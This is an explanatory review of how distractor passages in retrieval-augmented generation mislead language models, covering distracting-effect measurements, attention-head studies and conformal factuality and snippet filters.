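# Distractors in retrieval-augmented language models and the reliability of factuality filters

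## Retrieval, distractors and factuality filters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents related to a question, and a large language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can draw only on what training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so it has no access to last week's news or a company's internal records. Developers use retrieval to supply this information and to reduce the number of statements the model makes up.

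A retrieval-augmented language model depends on the passages its search returns. Some of these passages, called distractors, look relevant but don't support the right answer, and the model can take a false answer from them. One proposed safeguard is a factuality filter, which splits the finished answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes or flags the doubtful ones. Some filters come with a statistical guarantee about the claims that remain. Researchers disagree about how far that guarantee holds when distractors are present, partly because they use the same terms differently.

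### One question through the system

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a distractor with the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", to which the right answer is 12 February 1809. The early stages below follow the system in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), which was built to resemble those in industrial use.

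Before receiving any questions, the system cuts its collection of documents, the corpus, into short passages. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A cut in the wrong place can cause errors. For example, it may leave a passage that opens "He was born on 12 February 1809" but doesn't contain the name Lincoln. Leung and colleagues report a case in which a cut removed the sentence identifying a company's new platform as an online booking platform, and the system replied that the platform was not specified. The corpus itself may also contain errors. Their list of sixteen error types excludes these, which makes sense for engineers debugging a pipeline but means the list doesn't cover false documents.

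When the question arrives, the retriever converts it into the same kind of list and returns the passages whose lists lie closest. Closeness measures how much a passage resembles the question, so a close passage may not help answer it. As an example of a distractor, Amiraz and colleagues give a sentence dating the birth of Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, to 1 August 1843. The sentence contains the surname, the president's full name, a birth and a date, but not the answer.

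A reranker, usually a slower and more thorough model, then compares the question with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Only the top few are kept. Reranking can remove the sentence about Robert, or move it up because it looks relevant. It can also rank the good passage too low to be kept.

The surviving passages go into the prompt, the full text that the model receives, together with the question and some instructions. The instructions may tell the model to abstain if the passages lack the answer. Amiraz and colleagues use this instruction to measure a passage's distracting effect, which they define as the probability that the model answers anyway. Once the prompt is sent, no filter can catch an error until the model has produced an answer.

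Suppose the model writes: "Abraham Lincoln was born on 1 August 1843 in Kentucky." The place is right and the date belongs to the son. (A model can also go wrong with perfect passages in front of it, by inventing something or by preferring what it remembers.)

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with four parts. A parser splits the answer into two claims, one about the date and one about the place. A scorer, or verifier, then scores how well the reference text supports each claim. Claims that score below a threshold are removed. In the version with a guarantee, labelled examples are used to set the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, every claim kept is true. Finally, a merger joins the remaining claims into readable text. If the filter works, the user reads "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky."

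That sentence is true but does not answer the question. A filter can delete the wrong date but cannot replace it with 1809. If the verifier scores both claims low, the user gets nothing. If it scores the wrong date high, the error reaches the user after passing the check.

### Claims and entailment

The practice of checking answers in small pieces owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for grading long texts written by language models. Min and colleagues divide a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, because an ordinary sentence can be half right, like the one about Lincoln above. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. The score therefore measures agreement with the source rather than absolute truth, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself. That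 assumption is fairly safe for Wikipedia, which they used to check biographies, but much less safe for a handful of retrieved passages, one of which may be a distractor.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors or hide them. "He was born on 1 August 1843" is true of one Lincoln and false of the other, so the parser has to replace "he" with a name, and it can pick the wrong one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises existing tools for ignoring such ambiguity or assuming that it can always be resolved. One of them forces the model to resolve the reference from memory, which can add an error that wasn't in the answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the opposite problem, in which a paragraph blends two people of the same name into one who never existed. Claim-by-claim filters are not built to catch this, because every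 atomic fact passes when checked separately.

To score a claim, many verifiers rely on textual entailment. A text entails a claim if a person reading the text would normally conclude that the claim is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction. A text placing Lincoln's birth at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky entails that Lincoln was born in Kentucky; the bare statement about Kentucky does not entail the farm. Entailment models sort each pair of text and claim into three classes: entailed, contradicted, or neutral, where the text does not settle the matter. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, turn the classes into a score. Their system cuts the source into chunks *k* of several sizes and computes, for each claim *c*,

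Score(*c*) = max over *k* of P(entailed | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of P(contradicted | *k*, *c*).

If the source is neutral on a claim throughout, both terms are low and the claim scores near zero, which the system treats as unsupported rather than contradicted. Other verifiers prompt a general language model to rate the claim instead of using an entailment model.

The sentence about Robert does not entail that Abraham was born on 1 August 1843. A careful reader would say it rules this out, since a father cannot have the same date of birth as his son. A verifier that relies on shared names and dates could still give the claim a high score.

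### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Entailment is a relation between two texts and does not depend on whether either is true. This matters when interpreting the word "hallucination", the usual name for fluent but unfounded output, because its meaning has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking general-purpose models open questions, it came to cover factual errors as well.

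Different definitions of hallucination can lead to opposite judgements of the same output. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked for the address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might count this as a hallucination, while a researcher on open-domain questions might not. Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to a chosen reference for what counts as true and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes limiting the term to inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and keeping factual error separate. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both and divides it into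 factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

The two properties behind that division are more useful here than the word itself. A claim is factual if it agrees with the facts, and faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not that text is true.

When the retrieved text is false, an answer cannot be both faithful to it and correct. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to anyone who asked. An answer that names Germain as champion is false but faithful to the page, so an entailment check against the page would pass it. A model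 that disregarded the page and replied that no such contest took place would be correct but unfaithful.

Users sometimes want the answer according to a supplied document and sometimes want the facts. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) calls the first case strict mode and the second truth mode, in which the document is only evidence. A question about what an insurance policy covers, for example, calls for strict mode because the user wants the policy's terms.

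A filter's guarantee also depends on a standard of correctness. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), who introduced the guarantee in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, define an output as correct when a reference entails it. The reference can be as broad as the Wikipedia pages on a subject, and the guarantee holds for whatever definition of entailment the user adopts. If the reference is sound, faithfulness to it is nearly the same as factuality. Chen and colleagues assume a sound reference when they posit a retriever that always supplies enough material for the true answer. Without that assumption, a guarantee of "factuality" may only ensure faithfulness to whatever the search returned.

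### Three things called a distractor

Some distractors are true but irrelevant, like the sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln. Amiraz and colleagues mainly study passages that lack the right answer. They generate four kinds, none of which a careful reader would take as settling the question: a passage on a related topic, one set in a hypothetical situation where the answer would differ, one that mentions a wrong answer to deny it, and one that offers a wrong answer hedged with words like "may have been".

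Other distractors are false passages, such as a page giving 1812 as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) create misleading documents for their tests, for instance by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, or by keeping the right answer and negating the statement around it. Outside such tests, companies publish rankings that put their own product first, and chatbots repeat them, Germain told Scientific American.

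"Distractor" can also mean a false claim inserted into a model's output. Chen and colleagues took answers that a model had already written and replaced some of the true claims with false ones, called distractor claims. Another model wrote the replacements to look like mistakes it could plausibly make, and they kept a replacement only if that model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. They did not change the reference text given to the verifier.

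Labels in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Amiraz and colleagues would class the sentence about Robert as a clear distractor. Won and colleagues would call it an "unanswerable" document, a category they describe as not misleading the system, and they reserve "distracting" for misleading or inconsistent evidence. *NOVA* (2026) would class it as relevant noise, a category separate from counterfactual passages, while *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) uses "distracting" for both merely related and flatly contradicting documents. Two papers on "distracting passages" can therefore cover almost entirely different passages.

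Results about one kind of distractor do not automatically apply to another, because the errors have different causes and different remedies. When the sentence about Robert misleads a model, the model attaches a date to the wrong person. The text does not support that claim, so a model that read it correctly could have abstained, and a verifier that reads it correctly could still catch the error. The page with 1812 does contain an answer, though a false one, so an instruction to abstain when the answer is missing does not apply, and a verifier with only that page will confirm the error. Detecting it requires another source or the model's own memory. A model trained to disregard off-topic passages may therefore be no better protected against false ones.

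Distractor claims bypass the generator, so they test only the verifier and the threshold. The experimenter decides how many to insert, so the experiment cannot show how often bad passages produce bad claims. It may overestimate the filter's reliability, because the verifier checks claims against a sound reference that a deployed system might lack. It may also underestimate it, because the false claims, unlike ordinary mistakes, were selected for plausibility. Extending the results to misleading passages would require evidence that such passages lead models to write similar claims, and that the verifier can check those claims against something more reliable than the passage that caused them.

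### The views in dispute

Some researchers try to prevent errors before the answer is finished. Amiraz and colleagues train the answering model on passages chosen to be distracting. Won and colleagues put a small classifier in front of the model to reject misleading sets of documents, and Jin and colleagues adjust the model's word choices as it writes, to favour either the documents or its memory. The advantage is clear in the Lincoln example, where the user gets the correct date, 1809, only if the system answers correctly in the first place.

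Mohri and Hashimoto propose instead to filter the answer and attach a guarantee. Their method treats the model as a black box, so nobody has to work out why it went wrong. But the method needs labelled examples that are exchangeable with the cases met in use, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution.

Chen and colleagues distrust the guarantee because it depends on the labelled examples matching the data encountered in use. Distractors that appear in use but not among the labelled examples break that match.

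Nothing prevents a developer from cleaning the input and filtering the output as well. The dispute is over how much weight each defence can bear, and it turns on three questions:

- Do stronger models resist distractors? If they do, much of the work of prevention may come with better models, and filters will have fewer errors to catch.
- Can a verifier tell a plausible falsehood from a fact? Every filter needs scores that separate the two, with or without a guarantee.
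- Does adding distractor claims to the labelled examples restore the guarantee? And if it does, how much of the answer is left once the stricter threshold has done its work?

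## How a distracting passage changes an answer

### Early work, 2023 to 2024

An early study of distraction used school arithmetic and involved no retrieval. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to word problems that language models could already solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father. When the researchers varied the added sentence, no model consistently solved more than 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form. Sentences that shared words with the problem did more harm. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled version with synthetic problems. The models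 they tested chose wrong steps and also made more arithmetic mistakes. Missing information cannot explain these errors, because such problems contain all the information needed to answer them.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) studied this question in retrieval, using real Google queries and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. For each query, they placed other passages beside the gold passage, which was known to contain the answer. Some were related passages, which the search had ranked highly although they lacked the answer. For example, a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse is related to a query about the colour of Napoleon's horse. They picked the rest at random from the whole collection.

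With the gold passage alone, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 56% of the questions correctly. Adding one related passage cut this to 43%. Adding eighteen cut it to 38% when the gold passage was next to the question, and to 18% when it was in the middle of the passages. A single random passage lowered accuracy to 49%, but fourteen raised it to 59%, slightly above the score for the gold passage alone. Random passages also raised the accuracy of a second model, MPT, from 21% to 29%, but lowered that of a third, Falcon.

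Cuconasu and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which the prompt might not contain a gold passage. When they let the search supply four passages and filled the rest of the prompt with random ones, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's abstract gives this gain of 6.6 percentage points as a relative increase of 35%. They recommended retrieving three to five passages and padding the prompt with random text. They suggested that a model's attention sometimes collapses onto too few words and that extra text may prevent this, but they had no firm theory.

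### Do random passages help?

Later work undermined most of the evidence that padding helps. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results, including the sharp loss from a single related passage, but found problems in the set-up. The prompt's instructions were to answer in at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and to write NO-RES if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Many of the wrong answers were replies cut short by this limit, or NO-RES when the prompt contained the gold passage. Under the original settings, these failures became rarer as the number of documents grew, so random text appeared to help.

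Llama 3 answered 15% of the questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 69% with twelve random passages added. Without the random passages, nearly three quarters of its outputs were placeholder text, a row of underscores followed by a fragment of the instruction.

Mazuryk and colleagues then dropped the five-token rule and the NO-RES option, switched to the chat format the models were trained on, and raised the limit to 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added. Llama 2 fell from 81.3% to 78.9%, and Qwen 2.5 barely changed. Under a differently worded prompt, however, Qwen 2.5 still rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Random passages generally lowered these models' scores by zero to three points.

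The improved runs used only random passages, so they do not show whether a better prompt would also reduce the harm from related ones. The accuracy results of Amiraz and colleagues, discussed below, suggest that much of that harm remains, since newer models still lost several points. Random passages can also do harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Noise* that random documents lowered the scores of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, on tasks well beyond question answering. The 2024 contrast therefore holds only as a difference of degree. Related passages usually do more harm than random ones, which do not reliably help.

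### The distracting effect

Sorting irrelevant passages into related and random leaves a lot of variation inside the first group. Amiraz and colleagues, a team that includes Cuconasu and Filice, replaced the two classes with a score. They build a prompt from one question *q* and one passage *p* that does not contain the answer. The instructions tell the model to answer from the passage, to leave its own knowledge aside, and to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is then

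DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

where P is the probability that the model gives to NO-RESPONSE. Since the passage lacks the answer, abstaining is the correct reply, and whatever probability the model gives to other replies counts as distraction. A score near 0 means that the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 that it would almost certainly answer.

Amiraz and colleagues considered two alternatives to the abstention test. One compares the model's answers with and without the passage, but the result depends partly on what the model learned in training. The other puts the gold passage in the prompt and checks whether adding the distractor changes the answer, but this requires a gold passage for every question and measures two passages at once. The abstention test measures a single passage. It also takes little compute, because the software only reads the probability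 of the first token of NO-RESPONSE, and the model does not have to generate any text.

The test depends on the passage being irrelevant, so Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the right answer. They also use an entailment model to discard any that implies the answer in other words.

A harder problem is that a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory. The passage would then get a high score even if the answer were correct and owed nothing to the passage. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would raise the scores of all passages for a question by about the same amount, so the scores can still rank those passages. This is a fair defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the fixed cut-offs they also use. For example, with Falcon-3-3B, one of the seven models they tested, most passages scored close to the maximum, and on inspection the model often answered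 regardless of what the passage contained.

### Finding distractors and writing them

The obvious way to find a distractor is to run an ordinary search and take the highest-ranked passage that lacks the answer. Amiraz and colleagues did this with Wikipedia and four public sets of questions. They also devised a variant, answer-skewed retrieval, which looks for passages close to the question but far from its answer. An ordinary retriever searches with the question's own list of numbers, or vector. The variant searches with a different one:

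v = Q(q) − λD(a),

where Q converts questions into vectors, D converts documents, *a* is the right answer, and λ sets how strongly to push away from it. At λ = 0.5 the search returned almost the same passages as before. At λ = 2 it drifted off the topic, and the average distracting effect fell to 0.08. Amiraz and colleagues settled on λ = 1. The passages it finds are less distracting on average than those from ordinary search, but they are different passages, and for some questions they are the worst ones available.

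A small collection may contain no good distractor for a given question. For such cases Amiraz and colleagues had a strong language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write passages of the four types listed earlier. They give an example of each:

- Related topic: the sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln's birth.
- Hypothetical: for a question about the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, a passage about couples in ancient Rome who marked the occasion with a week-long hunting trip.
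- Negation: a passage that calls it a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
- Modal, their name for the hedged type: the suggestion that the builders of the pyramids may have used a sloping embankment of brick, earth and sand.

Of the four, modal passages distracted the models most on average and related-topic passages least, probably because a modal passage offers a candidate answer and a related-topic passage may not. Retrieved passages that had been reranked were more distracting than any of the written types. But for about 48% of questions, one of the other methods produced a more distracting passage than reranked search did. This variety matters for training as well as testing, since Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the hardest passages.

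Most scores lie near the top or bottom of the scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% were below 0.2 or above 0.8. The model therefore usually treated a passage as clearly useless or clearly sufficient, even though every passage in the test was irrelevant.

### Why better search finds worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues averaged the distracting effect of irrelevant passages at each position in the search results. Passages nearer the top tended to be more distracting. Adding a reranker further raised the average distracting effect in the top five positions. The pattern held for every model they tested.

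A selection effect explains this. An irrelevant passage ranks high only if it looks a lot like an answer, and the features that raise its rank are likely to mislead the answering model too. A reranker applies a stricter test, so the irrelevant passages that pass it are more convincing. Cuconasu and colleagues had seen a similar result when they replaced their default retriever with ADORE, which was trained on difficult near misses. With one related passage from ADORE beside the gold passage, Llama 2 scored 40.7%, compared with 42.8% when the related passage came from the default retriever. With four related passages, the scores were 36.3% and 38.0%, respectively.

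Reranking can easily improve answers overall, because a reranker also moves relevant passages up, and the averages cover only irrelevant ones. Testing with random passages, or passages from far down the results, will underestimate the harm that distractors do in a system with good search.

### A hard distractor beside the right passage

The distracting effect is measured with a single irrelevant passage in the prompt. In practice, a distractor often appears alongside a passage that contains the answer, called the gold passage. To test this case, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with either a hard distractor, whose distracting effect was above 0.8, or a weak one, whose effect was below 0.2. Because a passage's position affects how much a model uses it, they tested both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage points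 lost to each kind of distractor. The questions come from Natural Questions, the set of Google queries that Cuconasu and colleagues had also used.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a hard distractor | Points lost (hard) | Points lost (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 67.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
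| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 73.3 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Models lost roughly 6 to 11 points when given a hard distractor, and much less when given a weak one. This supports the measure, because a score taken without the gold passage predicts the harm done when the gold passage is present. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Llama-3.3-70B lost about half as many points as Llama-3.2-3B, but their results come from different sets of passages, because whether a passage counts as hard depends on the model's own score for it. The table shows how much a hard distractor hurts each model, but not how often each model encounters one.

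In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the gold passage explains that the film's executive producer approached Willie Nelson to write the song for its soundtrack. The distractor, which Claude wrote, says it is a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given the gold passage followed by the distractor, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When the second passage was instead about other Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly.

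Claude wrote the distractor as a modal passage, but it reads as a negation and never asserts the false answer. The model's answer repeats the film title but omits the denial. Neither passage supports that answer, so a verifier that checked it correctly against them would reject it. The distractor scored 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the models with seven or eight billion parameters, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B's score is weak evidence that the passage distracted it, because that model seldom abstains. Its wrong answer when it also had the gold passage is better evidence.

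Model size did not help in another of their examples, which asks when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. The search returned a passage saying that episodes with Funimation's later English soundtrack aired there on 29 September 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models, including the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when it also had the gold passage.

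A person who saw only the Funimation passage might well make the same mistake, since it mentions no earlier broadcast, and a verifier given only that passage might also accept the date. The model can reject *Smokey and the Bandit II* by reading carefully, but to reject 2007 it has to notice that another passage gives an earlier date and that the question asks for the first.

Amiraz and colleagues report that rankings of passages by distracting effect correlate strongly between every pair of models. They conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. That is reasonable for averages, so one model's scores can help choose test passages for another. It is less reliable for any single passage. For example, a passage about the history of the rhyme "Roses are red" scored 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.09 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B.

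### Attention to the distractor

Adding a distractor to an otherwise unchanged prompt lowers accuracy, so the distractor almost certainly causes the extra errors. How it does so inside the model is less clear. Most research has looked at attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. For each new token, many small components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next.

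Cuconasu and colleagues mapped these attention weights for one wrong answer, where Llama 2 gave more attention to a related passage than to the gold passage. Lee and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. For example, a problem might begin by saying that you have a cat and a dog, then give the irrelevant probability that the two animals have certain weights. Strong attention to the added text was far more common when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

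Lee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models often rely on distractors, but the finding is a correlation and has other explanations. The error might cause the attention, because a model that has already gone wrong and is writing about the cat's weight will attend to the sentence about it. Harder problems might also cause both more errors and more searching through the text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also attend to a distractor in order to identify and dismiss it.

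Two of their other results fit the idea that distractors confuse the model, but do not prove it. When distractors more closely resembled the question, the models wrote more reasoning and were right less often. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text. The models' uncertainty about the next token also grew steadily as the number of hard distractors rose from zero to ten.

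### Switching off attention heads

To show that attention causes an error, a researcher has to change the attention and see whether the output changes. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did such an experiment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They first documented an effect they call contextual entrainment, in which a token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, whether or not it is relevant. When the prompt includes the statement that Japan is in Asia, Llama-3.1-8B gives a higher probability to "Asia" as the continent where Greece is located. The single word "Asia" in the prompt is enough to raise that probability, and even random words become more likely after they appear in the prompt. These probabilities usually start between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

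Meaning affects the size of the boost. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia". A related sentence could also help by showing what sort of answer was wanted. When the model had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, its top suggestions included "love" and "football" until the prompt included a sentence about Russian in Russia.

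Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They attached an on/off switch to every head in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to reduce the distracting token's advantage while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this identified 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. In one test, the model had to name the capital of Nigeria after a sentence that gave Moscow as the capital of Germany. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely continuations. With the 36 heads off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the capital-city tests, the distracting token's average rank fell from about 38 to about 1,290, not far from its rank of 1,757 when the prompt contained no distracting sentence. The model's performance on unrelated tasks fell only slightly.

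This is causal evidence that those heads produce most of the boost, and it explains why a wrong word becomes more likely. It does not explain why models sometimes answer with that word, because in the capital-city tests the correct token ranked first on average with and without the distracting sentence, both before and after the intervention. Niu and colleagues also used very short prompts, usually a single statement and a question, and did not test standard RAG datasets.

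They found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, with some overlap. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that if each kind of fact has its own heads, a repair may need a separate search for each kind. Liu and Chu (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. They tested whole sentences on 26 models and found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more likely as a reply even if it is false. They also found heads that recurred across many kinds of fact, and switching off 2% to 4% of all heads reduced the effect without hurting performance. Larger models were less likely to repeat the prompt, but the prompt had more influence on the probability of other sentences.

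### When the wrong association wins

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) examine why a model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In their example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" fits both men but is tied more closely to Clapton in the model's training text, and that this association outweighs the explicit exclusion.

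They call each such association a key and write the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) P(y | x, k),

where the sum runs over the competing keys *k*. The second factor is the probability of the answer once a key has been selected. A model that knows the relevant fact will give the right answer almost every time it selects the right key. It can still fail if the first factor favours the wrong key, either because that association was more common in training or because the words of the prompt are tied to it more closely.

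Tong and colleagues tested the account by replacing the internal representation of one prompt keyword at a time with an average one and measuring the change in the model's preference between the two candidates. Single keywords often had a large effect in both correct and wrong answers, so reliance on a keyword is not by itself a sign of error. Pairs of keywords had opposing effects somewhat more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in correct ones (13.7%).

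In a second experiment, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three existing models on facts about them, varying how often a fact shared by both people in a pair appeared for one of them. The more often the models had seen the fact associated with that person, the more it pushed them towards that person. On the same scale, this shift rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. The experiment shows that frequency in training causes a preference, but not that it caused any particular mistake about real people.

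Tong and colleagues use the term "context distraction" for errors in which the model has learned the answer but the prompt favours a competing association. On questions about scientists, limited to facts the model had demonstrably learned, they classified 57% of errors this way. They assigned the labels afterwards from the model's behaviour, and caution that the labels do not identify a mechanism. The misleading words were in the question itself, not in a retrieved passage.

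The account might extend to retrieval. The Funimation passage, for example, ties *One Piece* and Cartoon Network to a date in 2007, and that link may outweigh the correct date in the gold passage. A direct test would put a gold passage and a hard distractor in the same prompt, neutralise the distractor's key phrase or switch off the entrainment heads, and check whether the model then answers correctly. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues ran that test, so it is still a guess that their mechanisms explain the losses Amiraz and colleagues measured.

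## The case for cleaning the context and training the model

When a distractor misleads a model that also has the gold passage, even a perfect factuality filter can only delete the wrong answer, which leaves the user without an answer. The main argument for prevention is that keeping the distractor out of the prompt, or training the model to ignore it, can give the user the correct answer instead.

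False passages are another reason to act before the model answers. A filter that checks claims against those same passages may confirm the error, whereas a developer who acts earlier can remove the false passage or have the model weigh it against its own knowledge.

Some of this work happens in the search. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems and defences against them, describes removing poisoned or low-authority text from the corpus and training retrievers to separate relevant documents from misleading but plausible ones. But the irrelevant passages that a stricter search still returns tend to be more distracting, so prevention also needs safeguards between the search and the finished answer.

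### Choosing snippets with a guarantee

Many RAG systems give the model a fixed number of top-ranked passages, or every passage above a fixed similarity score. Under either rule, the developer doesn't know how much useful evidence is discarded. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, a general method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter applies the same method to the claims in an answer.

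Chakraborty and colleagues split the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters. Each snippet *s* gets a score A(q, s) for the question *q*, and a lower score means that the snippet looks more relevant. One version computes the score from the vectors of the question and the snippet, and another asks GPT-4o to rate relevance. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, also labels a calibration set, marking which snippets support an answer. If *n* of them do, the threshold is

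τ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among those *n* snippets,

and the system keeps every snippet that scores τ or lower. With 99 relevant snippets and α = 0.05, τ is the 95th smallest score. If a new relevant snippet is exchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of scoring τ or lower. The guarantee is

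P(the system keeps s | s is relevant) ≥ 1 − α.

On two test collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, conformal filtering kept the target share of relevant snippets or slightly more. A fixed rule that kept the top 30 snippets for each question did worse on NeuCLIR, removing 30% of the text and losing 24% of the relevant snippets. The conformal version based on vectors removed 35% of the text at a target loss of 10%.

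Chakraborty and colleagues measured answer quality only on NeuCLIR, by comparing answers with facts that human annotators had listed. The score rose from 0.69 with all the snippets to 0.72 at the 95% target, where filtering removed 22% of the text. At the 80% target it was 0.68, not significantly different from the unfiltered score. The gain at the 95% target is small, but filtering also shortens the prompt and requires no retraining.

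The guarantee does not limit distractors, because the formula for τ uses only the scores of relevant snippets. A distractor gets through whenever it scores at least as well as the weakest relevant snippets that the threshold has to admit. The sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln's birth would probably do so easily. Raising the target from 90% to 95% loosens the threshold, which lets in more distractors as well as more evidence.

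The guarantee also covers one relevant snippet at a time. If an answer needs five snippets and the system loses each independently, a 95% target keeps all five only 77% of the time. A snippet counts as relevant if the labelling model marked it so, though the researchers checked a tenth of the labels by hand. The labels reflect whether snippets support an answer, not whether they are true, so a false page on the right subject could count as relevant. The experiments did not include deliberately false documents.

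### Making sure the answer is in the prompt

Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLARE*, had earlier proposed a similar guarantee for each question as a whole. For every calibration question, they go down the ranked passages until they reach one that could answer it, and record how similar that passage is to the question. They choose a cut-off that, for example, 95% of the recorded similarities exceed. For each new question, the system puts every passage above the cut-off in the prompt. If the calibration questions are representative, about 95% of prompts will contain at least one passage with the answer.

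A stricter target makes the prompt longer. Rouzrokh and colleagues warn that the passages may exceed the model's input limit or impair its performance. They also point out that a search that works properly will return documents that contradict each other, and they leave it to the answering model to tell the user about the conflict. They report no experiments, so they don't measure how many distractors are retrieved along with the answer. A false passage could even satisfy the guarantee by itself, because a page that wrongly gives 1812 as the year of Lincoln's birth could still answer the question.

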